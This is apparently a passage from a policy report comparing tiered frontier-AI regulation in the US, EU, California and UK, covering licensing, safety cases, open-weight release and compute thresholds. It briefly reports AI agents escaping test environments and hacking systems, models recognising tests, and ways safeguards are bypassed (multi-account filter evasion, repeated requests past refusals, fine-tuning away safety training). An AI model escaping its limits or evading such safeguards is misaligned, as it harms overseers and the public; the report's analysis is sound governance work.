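A narrow tier also reduces the number of permit applications. If every model in CSIS's May 2026 count had needed the four permits in the 2024 bill, the agency would have handled about 72 applications with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 12 with a threshold of 10^26. Reviews could still add four months to the development of a top-tier model if a panel took its full 60 days over the training permit and another 60 over the deployment permit. Delay can also reduce safety by keeping a model that is good at finding software flaws from the people who fix them. Early release to trusted defenders, as with Mythos 5, partly addresses this problem.

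Regulators may not know enough to make good licensing decisions. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise can come to depend on the companies it supervises, and that premature rules may be hard to change. To address these problems, the 2024 bill provides for higher pay for specialists, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill provides for several years of testing. Limiting licences to the top tier would let a small staff spend longer on each model, but these would be the newest models and the hardest to judge. The objection therefore remains serious, particularly for training licences, because officials have only a forecast of what a model will be able to do.

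In the United States, licensing would also face a constitutional challenge. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government would block speech before publication. Mowshowitz replies that such critics object to almost every bill, but that doesn't show Duffield is wrong about this one. A better reply is that the government already licenses dangerous products, and that a permit based on hacking ability concerns what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses. It is unsettled how far courts would accept this argument.

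Shrinking the top tier does little to answer Duffield's objection, because officials would still decide whether some companies could publish their models. Precise criteria and quick appeals would probably help more. Compute licences and security rules for training are easier to defend, since they regulate equipment and precautions instead of publication. The executive branch also has no authority to create a permit system by itself, but Congress could solve that problem by passing a law. Just Security expects courts to block any permit system without a plausible basis in statute.

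A narrower tier, however, leaves out a larger number of dangerous models. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, a developer that spent $900 million on training would need no permit, whatever its model could do. The group's 2024 bill would have required that developer to test every month and apply for permits if the results were alarming.

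## The United Kingdom: voluntary testing and the case for a statutory tier

The United Kingdom has no licensing system for AI models and no law written for frontier AI, but in practice it has two informal tiers. Regulators apply ordinary law to uses of AI, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tests the most advanced models before release if their developers agree.

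### How the informal tiers work

In February 2026 a minister said that data protection, competition, equality and online safety law already applies to AI (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Most of these laws depend on what a system does. If a recruiter uses AI to rank job applicants and it marks down women, equality law applies much as it would if a manager had done the ranking, whether the model took 10^23 or 10^27 FLOP to train.

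The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, calls the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates their work, so some victims cannot get redress. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. A recruiter using an AI system, for example, might have to answer for a bias that the developer was better placed to find.

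*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for both developers and deployers. The committee also wants an oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). These changes would strengthen the baseline tier but would not create a top tier.

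AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In October they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model enters this upper tier when AISI wants to test it and the developer consents. AISI can therefore choose a model because it seems capable, without counting FLOP. But the developer has no legal duty to hand the model over, wait for the results or act on them.

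Access to models has been a problem from the start. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by the middle of 2024, a committee of MPs had found that the institute could not get access to some of these models. In his October 2026 statement, Narayan said the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access".

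### The frontier bill that did not follow

The sector-based approach dates from a March 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including fairness, transparency and safety, and proposed no new law for AI. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, published just before the 2024 election, judged that approach right.

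Labour won the election after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim. Such a law would have added a statutory top tier above the existing rules on how AI is used, but no bill followed. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a new administration disbanded the science and technology department, which had led on AI policy.

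That same month, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Members of the House of Lords went further and called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

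### Ten gaps, and which of them need a top tier

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, makes the most detailed case for legislation. The committee had opened its inquiry five weeks earlier with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to them, followed by AISI and senior officials.

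The report praises AISI but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that developers will provide models before release or disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The report identifies ten gaps. Some are reasons to create a top tier, while others are reasons for rules that cover every developer.

| Gap | Who a rule should cover | Reason |
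|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | All developers | A death or a theft is equally bad whichever model contributed to it |
| Legal power to get access to models | Top tier | AISI can test only a few models well |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Top tier | Few people are qualified to do it |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Top tier | New dangers will probably appear there first |
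| Safety evidence before release | Top tier | The evidence is expensive to produce and to judge |
| Incident reporting | All developers | It costs little until something goes wrong |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Mainly the top tier | Officials need test results to act before a release |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Any model with a dangerous capability | Nobody can recall published weights |
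| Liability and redress | All developers | Victims need a remedy whatever the model's size |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All developers | Staff at a small company may see a danger first |

AISI could not test every model on the British market, so a right of access needs a rule for which models it covers. At present, developers largely decide for themselves which models are powerful enough to need independent tests. In its invitation to the four companies, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee asked whether developers should make that decision.

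Britain could borrow the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since developers that sell in Europe already have to estimate their compute. If developers had to notify AISI of each model above the threshold, the institute could choose which ones to examine. Testing all eighteen or so models in CSIS's May 2026 count would have left AISI with five or six specialists per model. AISI could also have the power to call in a smaller model that looked dangerous.

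The case for limiting a power to stop models to the top tier is weaker. Officials would use the power most often on the models they test, because they are most likely to have evidence about those. But a power that officials seldom use puts almost no burden on a small developer, unlike a duty to write reports. Parliament could extend the power to any model that meets a strict test of imminent harm, which would avoid the FRONTIER Act's gap below 10^26 FLOP.

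The committee thinks that filling the gaps one at a time may not be enough. It proposes combining five approaches:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm would strengthen the baseline tier most. A general duty can apply to every developer without a threshold, because its requirements grow with the danger. A company that makes a model for sorting invoices might meet them with a few tests, while a company whose model can find software flaws would have to do far more.

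British health and safety law already combines a general duty with a top tier. Every employer must protect workers and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable", and the operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms must also produce a safety case. The weakness of a general duty for AI is that nobody would check most small developers in advance, so a regulator might learn only after an accident that one had neglected its duty.

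Liability takes effect even later, but it would address the complaint from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. If the applicants in the earlier example could sue the developer as well as the recruiter, the developer would have a reason to look for the bias before selling the model.

### How a safety case works

The committee called for safety evidence before release. In other dangerous industries, such evidence usually takes the form of a safety case. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

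A safety case has three parts: a claim, an argument for it, and evidence that supports each step of the argument. Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot based on a model that could, without safeguards, help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Its safety case might run as follows:

- **Claim:** in its first year, the service will not give any novice enough help to make the pathogen.
- **Argument:** a novice would need detailed answers to at least five technical questions. A filter stops nearly all such questions, and the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests, so nobody will collect five answers.
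- **Evidence:** the filter blocked 9,990 of 10,000 dangerous requests in a test.

If each request has an independent 0.1 percent chance of getting past the filter, the chance that one account obtains five answers before the developer closes it is less than one in 20 billion.

A regulator should still reject this case. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but a person who finds a trick that beats the filter once can probably use it again. The fifth answer may then be almost as easy to get as the first. The argument also assumes one account per person. Someone who opened 300 accounts and made 20 requests from each would get about six answers even if the filter worked as well as it did in the test.

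The regulator would also examine where the evidence came from. If the developer's own staff wrote all 10,000 requests in a week, the test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do in six months. The claim may also be too narrow, because it covers users of the chatbot but not a thief who steals the weights or an employee who uses the model before its release.

The developer could respond by checking customers' identities, looking for suspicious requests spread across accounts, and giving outside testers a month to defeat the filter. If the testers failed, the case would be much stronger. It would still need updating, because a new way around the filter, discovered after release, could immediately invalidate the evidence.

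The developer might instead claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help, in which case the filter hardly matters. The regulator would then have to determine whether the testers had found everything the model could do, which is hard when models can recognise a test.

Even a well-argued case cannot be judged until somebody decides how much risk is acceptable, which is why the first gap on the committee's list matters so much to the rest. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must make that decision, not companies. The decision will be difficult. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

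The "reasonably practicable" standard offers a starting point. Broadly, it requires a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's test. It would almost certainly require the $100 million safeguard in the earlier example, which the FRONTIER Act might not. But both tests depend on the same uncertain estimates.

### Open-weight release

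The safety case for the chatbot would no longer hold if the developer published the model's weights. Anyone could run the model without the filter, and the developer could not close their accounts or withdraw the model after finding a mistake. The committee therefore asks for stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible.

The committee is also concerned about how quickly these models may spread. Chinese developers are producing more of them, and they are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. The committee expects that AI systems developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy, where the risks may grow faster than anyone's ability to monitor them.

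An outright ban would lose the benefits of models that researchers and small companies can inspect and adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness instead. Developers could share more capable models if they had shown that doing so was safe in the circumstances, and would restrict access where there was a credible threat of misuse.

A developer could demonstrate this with a safety case. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to show that the model cannot give dangerous help even after someone has removed its safety training. Testers can check this by fine-tuning a copy. If the copy is dangerous, the developer could still offer the model through its own servers, where the filter and the account checks would work. A compute threshold would be a poor way to decide which models need this test, since a small model can fail it and a large one can pass.

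Such a rule would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. A Chinese laboratory can post a model's weights online without having a British customer, office or bank account. Britain could forbid companies to build products on the model, but a person who wanted to make a weapon would ignore the ban. The committee's proposals for a convention and for criminal penalties address this problem more directly. The committee has also called for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention when it leads the G20 in 2027.

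### The October package and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government had announced its own measures on 12 October, while the committee was preparing to open its inquiry. Most of them aim to make Britain harder to attack. The government extended the work of two pilot programmes that had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. It also began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said it would explore how British hardware expertise could help check developers' claims about their systems.

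Fixing government software has an advantage over any tiered law, because an attacker can't exploit a repaired flaw with either a frontier model or a cheap one. But the package did not require developers to do anything. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," though no British law requires them to follow that advice.

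A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest change that would help the government learn how cyber incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from happening again. The government would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

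Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the same clause much more broadly. Smith says it would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Both accounts could be right if the clause grants wide powers that ministers intend to use narrowly. In that case, the later regulations will determine most of what developers must do. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little chance to scrutinise it.

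The bill regulates organisations that provide essential services. According to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, these include drinking water, transport, energy, health, data centres and some digital services. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister says the government kept the bill's scope narrow because failures in these services could threaten lives.

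On Smith's reading, the bill could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Coverage would then depend on how a model is used rather than on a compute threshold. The bill could cover a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that helped to run a power grid, but might not cover one trained with 10^27 FLOP if no essential service relied on it.

The clause could therefore extend to small and open-weight models that the American frontier laws do not cover. It suits failures of AI inside essential services, such as an agent that shuts down a pumping station by mistake. It is much less suited to outside attacks, because the model that a criminal uses to hack a hospital is not one of the hospital's suppliers. It would also do little about biological weapons, since a model that helped someone make one might have no connection to any essential service.

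A separate power in the bill would let ministers direct essential services during an imminent or live threat to national security. Ministers could presumably use it to tell a hospital to disconnect an AI agent. As the government describes it, the power covers the regulated organisation, so it would not by itself let ministers order a developer to withdraw the model from everyone else.

### Why ministers oppose a frontier law

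On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he then put forward four principles: humans should be able to control AI at every level; developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly; independent experts, perhaps embedded in the companies, should check how developers manage risk; and policy should seek to maximise AI's benefits.

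These principles overlap with several of the gaps the committee identified, but Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, asked whether the companies would go along with them, and complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence.

Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models, and that no country could pass such a law alone, according to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for such tests to become the norm.

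Losing access to the newest models would harm Britain. Smith writes that the country has no developer of its own that makes leading general-purpose models, and that its companies need the newest ones to find flaws in their software before attackers do. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the US.

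That comparison gives Reynolds only modest support. Britain has no frontier law and still had most of the EU's problem. If the AI Act explained the whole difference, it would account for four releases in every hundred. A frontier law could have a larger effect in Britain, because it is a smaller market and companies would lose less by staying away, but a narrow law would demand much less than the EU does.

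Having no law does not guarantee access either. The American export order against Anthropic in June 2026 cut off British users too, and the October negotiations over AISI's access involved the US government as well as the developers.

More specifically, officials fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to a report in *The Guardian* cited by Constantin. The risk is real because AISI depends on companies' goodwill. A company may share an unreleased model more freely with researchers than with officials who could use the results to punish it. Parliament could reduce the risk by keeping AISI as a research body and giving enforcement to another body, although companies would still worry about what AISI passed on.

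Whether developers withheld products from the UK would depend largely on which duties a British law contained. A developer that earned £1 billion a year in the UK would lose about £80 million for each month it withheld its products. It would be unlikely to leave just because it had to give AISI access to a model for a few weeks and send copies of safety documents it had already written for the EU or California. It would have more reason to delay a British launch if it needed approval first. Model access is therefore probably the safest top-tier duty to start with, and a power to block releases is probably the riskiest.

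Reynolds also argues that no country could pass such a law alone, but this is too strong. The EU and three US states have already put duties on leading developers, and Byrne replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. However, Britain alone cannot control what American and Chinese companies train, how they use a model internally or whether they publish its weights. If a dangerous model escaped from an American laboratory, a British law on sales would not keep it out of Britain.

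The committee also disputes the idea that safety rules would hold back growth. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that people and businesses will not adopt technology they don't trust. Recent incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments and accessed government systems, have already damaged that trust. The argument about trust is a plausible reason to expect some economic benefit from regulation, but it is hard to say how much adoption a frontier law would add, especially if it also delayed the newest models.

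## The same dangerous capability in a cheaper model: four models under four regimes

How long a rule aimed at the most advanced models can contain a dangerous capability depends on how quickly cheaper models gain it.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with C0 FLOP, and the compute needed to reach it falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer needs C0 / g^t FLOP. This falls below a threshold T after ln(C0/T) / ln(g) years.

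Suppose a capability first needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice the main American threshold and twenty times the European one. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, developers can reach the capability with less than 10^26 FLOP after about 0.6 years, and with less than 10^25 after about 2.7 years.

A more recent estimate of g shortens these periods considerably. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that g is around 10 when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

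| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Time until less than 10^26 FLOP is enough | Time until less than 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 12 months | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 4 months | 1.3 years |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 2 months | 9 months |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so if g is 10, which is Ho's best guess, the EU's threshold covers the capability for one year longer. If g is 2, it does so for more than three years longer.

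The result is most sensitive to g when g is small. Raising g from 2 to 3 takes 19 months off the time to reach the EU threshold, while raising it from 10 to 50 takes off only about six. Estimates much higher than Ho's therefore change the result less than one might expect. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research group MIRI, reaches its figure by finding the model that has matched each level of capability with the least training compute, then weighting the resulting trends. At 60 times a year, reaching the EU threshold still takes almost nine months.

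All of these estimates are shaky, because researchers often don't know how much compute was used to train a model and have few models to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one of the studies Ho draws on, gives an example of how badly a direct comparison can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

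The formula also assumes that large and small developers benefit equally from better methods, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that large developers benefit more. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new model architecture and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs get bigger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, in which only a factor of about 2.6 does not depend on scale.

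If that is right, a developer with little compute gets much less from each new method, and the cost of reaching a given capability may fall more slowly than the table suggests. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP to models trained with 100,000 times as much. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, which a small developer can often copy or buy.

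### How quickly open-weight models have caught up

The best recent evidence comes from hacking tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

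In a longer test, the models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the results don't cover other capabilities.

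Open-weight models were further behind on the hardest tasks. Later in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts.

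By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted because of this ability. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a similar lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and Mythos Preview from April (165). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

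There is less evidence on biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. It also found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the paper's prompts on dangerous biological topics.

These lags measure how soon other developers match a capability, not how much compute they need to do so. An open-weight model can still take a lot of compute to train. If a developer matches a leading model six months after its release with a third of the compute, g is 9, but if it uses as much compute as the leader did, the match is no evidence of greater efficiency. The second case is less worrying for a compute threshold, because the follower's model crosses it too.

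The capability is also cheap to use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the price of a given score on several benchmarks falls about threefold a year through better methods and another 1.3-fold through better hardware. If hacking followed the same trend, a $1,000 attack would cost about $250 a year later.

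### Why training compute misses some of these models

Distillation can reduce the compute needed for a capability much faster than the formula predicts. A small model trained on a larger model's answers avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce them. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. At the same ratio, a copy of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, and a company could start training it as soon as it had access to the original. That ratio probably won't hold for modern models on hard tasks, but even a copy that took five times as much compute would be below the American threshold.

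Many efficiency estimates leave out the compute used to train the parent model, so they count distillation as an efficiency gain. This makes them a poor guide to how much compute someone would need to develop a capability independently, but more useful for predicting which models a law will cover. The European Commission also excludes the parent's training compute and, on a plain reading, so does SB 53.

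Distillation requires a parent model that somebody has already trained, so a dangerous capability should still usually appear first in an expensive model.

Post-training can also change what a model can do without a new large training run. Z.ai's page on *GLM-5.3* attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, and Z.ai admits that this ability developed faster than it expected. The EU and California count post-training compute, but danger can increase much more than FLOP does.

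Neither counts **the compute people use after training**, when a model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, running it 100 times gives a 99.4 percent chance of at least one solution. Repeated attempts work best when it is easy to tell which answer is right. An attack on a program either works or fails within moments, whereas checking an answer in biology may take weeks in a laboratory.

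*Beyond Training* suggests, with illustrative figures, that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that reasons and tries repeatedly. The person who runs the model chooses how much compute to use for reasoning and repeated attempts, so its developer can't report the amount in advance. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the AI Act's threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's abilities unless regulators stretch its wording quite far.

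Regulators could instead watch how people use models. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not highly skilled. Large bills might help a cloud provider spot a dangerous user, but a $1,000 attack would hardly stand out. In AISI's network test, a full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

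### Four models with the same dangerous capability

Four hypothetical models can each turn a software flaw into a working attack without human help. Their developers offer them in the EU, California and the UK.

- **The flagship** is a closed model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Its developer earns $20 billion a year and spends more than that on AI.
- **The startup's model** took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch. The startup earns €5 million a year.
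- **The distilled model** took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute used to generate its training data. A mid-sized company trained it from scratch on the answers of another developer's larger model, and has never trained anything bigger.
- **The modified model** is an open-weight model that one company trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a five-person security firm then fine-tuned with 2 × 10^23. The firm publishes the new weights.

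If the capability had needed all of the flagship's compute at first, tenfold yearly efficiency gains would let the startup reach it after about 18 months. The mid-sized company could reach it after about 28 months, or sooner with distillation.

| Model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Current UK practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Top tier | Top tier | Highest of three tiers, with a licensed verifier | AISI tests it if the developer agrees |
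| Startup's model | Top tier, unless the startup rebuts the presumption | No frontier duties | No duties | AISI could ask to test it |
| Distilled model | Baseline tier, unless the Commission designates it | No frontier duties | No duties | AISI could ask to test it |
| Modified model | No provider duties for the firm; top tier for the original developer | Probably none for the firm; the original developer is covered | Probably none for the firm; the original developer is covered | AISI can test it without permission |

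Only the flagship is in the highest tier under every regime that has one. Even for the flagship, the FRONTIER Act's reporting schedule could be too slow. A verifier must report at least every six months, and open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking. A rival could publish a model with the same capability before the verifier delivers its second report.

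The startup's duties depend most on where it operates. In the EU it has the same duties as the flagship's developer, and the maximum fine of €15 million is three times its annual revenue. In the United States it has no frontier duties. If the startup rebutted the EU's presumption, it would be free of the top-tier duties there, but its model would still be just as good at hacking.

The distilled model falls outside the EU's top tier because the company didn't build it from the larger model's weights. If it had, it would have had to count the compute used to train them, and the total would have been above 10^25 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

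In the EU, the security firm would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original model's compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It used about 0.3 percent of that. The limit is nearly seven times the threshold for the top tier, so a company could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify this model without becoming a provider, while a company that trained a much weaker model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have every top-tier duty.

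In the UK, the most tightly controlled model, the flagship, is the hardest for officials to examine because AISI needs the developer's consent to test it before release. Anyone can download the modified model. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open-weight models in July, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request. If AISI found the modified model dangerous, it could do little more than warn the people who defend important systems.

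### Who should answer for modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

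Suppose a downstream developer takes a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and applies a technique that improves its benchmark performance as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would. On that benchmark, the modified model would perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above even the American threshold. If the modification took 1 percent of the original compute, it would use 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The developer would have to use more than 30 times that amount to become a provider under the EU's rule of thumb. The gain may be limited to one kind of task, but it would still matter if that task were hacking.

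Downstream developers can also remove safeguards, sometimes by accident. Williams and colleagues describe one study in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened a model's safety training, and another in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions. As of March 2025, though, Williams and colleagues had found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing real harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible.

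The most direct response would be to make downstream developers test their modified models for new dangers and report incidents. Williams and colleagues doubt this would work as a general rule. These developers are too numerous and varied, from hobbyists to multinationals, for one set of duties to suit them all. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modifications of others. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed, and compliance would cost small firms proportionally more.

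The numbers support this objection. A screening rule that exempted 99.9 percent of the models on Hugging Face would still leave 900 to examine, and AISI has only a little over 100 technical specialists. The EU's one-third rule keeps the number manageable by exempting nearly everyone, including people who make small but dangerous changes to a model.

Governments could instead make the original, or upstream, developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification, for example by limiting what customers may change. This involves far fewer companies, and most of them can afford the work. But they can't predict every modification, and they might restrict harmless ones to protect themselves. For open-weight models, the rule would have to take effect before release.

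A third possibility is to leave the law as it is, publish voluntary guidance and clarify when a downstream developer is liable for harm. This would cost careful firms little and give them a reason to test, but it would do almost nothing about people who intend to cause harm or who could not pay for the damage.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining these approaches. Governments would issue guidance now, include modification risks in any rules for upstream developers, and prepare narrow duties for downstream developers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Such duties would suit the security firm in the example, because it is improving an already powerful model and publishing the result. Having to test the model's hacking ability before publication would be a modest burden for a firm whose business is security, but the same duty would make little sense for a hospital that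 fine-tunes a small model to summarise patients' notes.

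## How thresholds are updated and models reclassified

A threshold that sorts these four models well today would soon sort them badly, because training keeps getting cheaper, the best models keep improving, and developers keep modifying models they have already released. Lawmakers can update the tiers in several ways, each with different weaknesses.

### Changing the number

A law can set a threshold and let a regulator revise it, as the European Commission can with its 10^25 FLOP threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, though only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. With this approach, companies can tell whether the rules apply to them, and people who follow the technology choose the new figure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating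 both the thresholds and the rules for counting compute.

Updating thresholds through agency rulemaking is slow. According to the Institute for Law and AI, a US agency takes from several months to several years to propose a rule, consider public comments and publish a final version. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 30 during an 18-month rulemaking. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline or letting the agency skip steps.

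Developers may also challenge an updated threshold in court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Suppose Congress covered every model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, as an early version of SB 1047 did, and an agency announced that 10^25 FLOP now reached that level. The Institute for Law and AI expects that developers could challenge the new figure unless the law explicitly authorized the agency to set it. An agency with explicit power to change only the compute figure might still be unable to respond to a breakthrough that didn't involve training compute. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the US Congress, asked the Commerce Secretary only to recommend changes at least every two years, which avoids the legal problem but relies on Congress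 to act.

If the compute threshold isn't revised, more and more models will enter the tier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that about 165 models will pass 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306, and that each year will add more than the last. Its central forecast for the end of 2026 is 77. CSIS's May 2026 count of about 18 is far lower, but part of the gap must come from different counting methods, because Epoch AI had already listed about 30 such models in April 2025.

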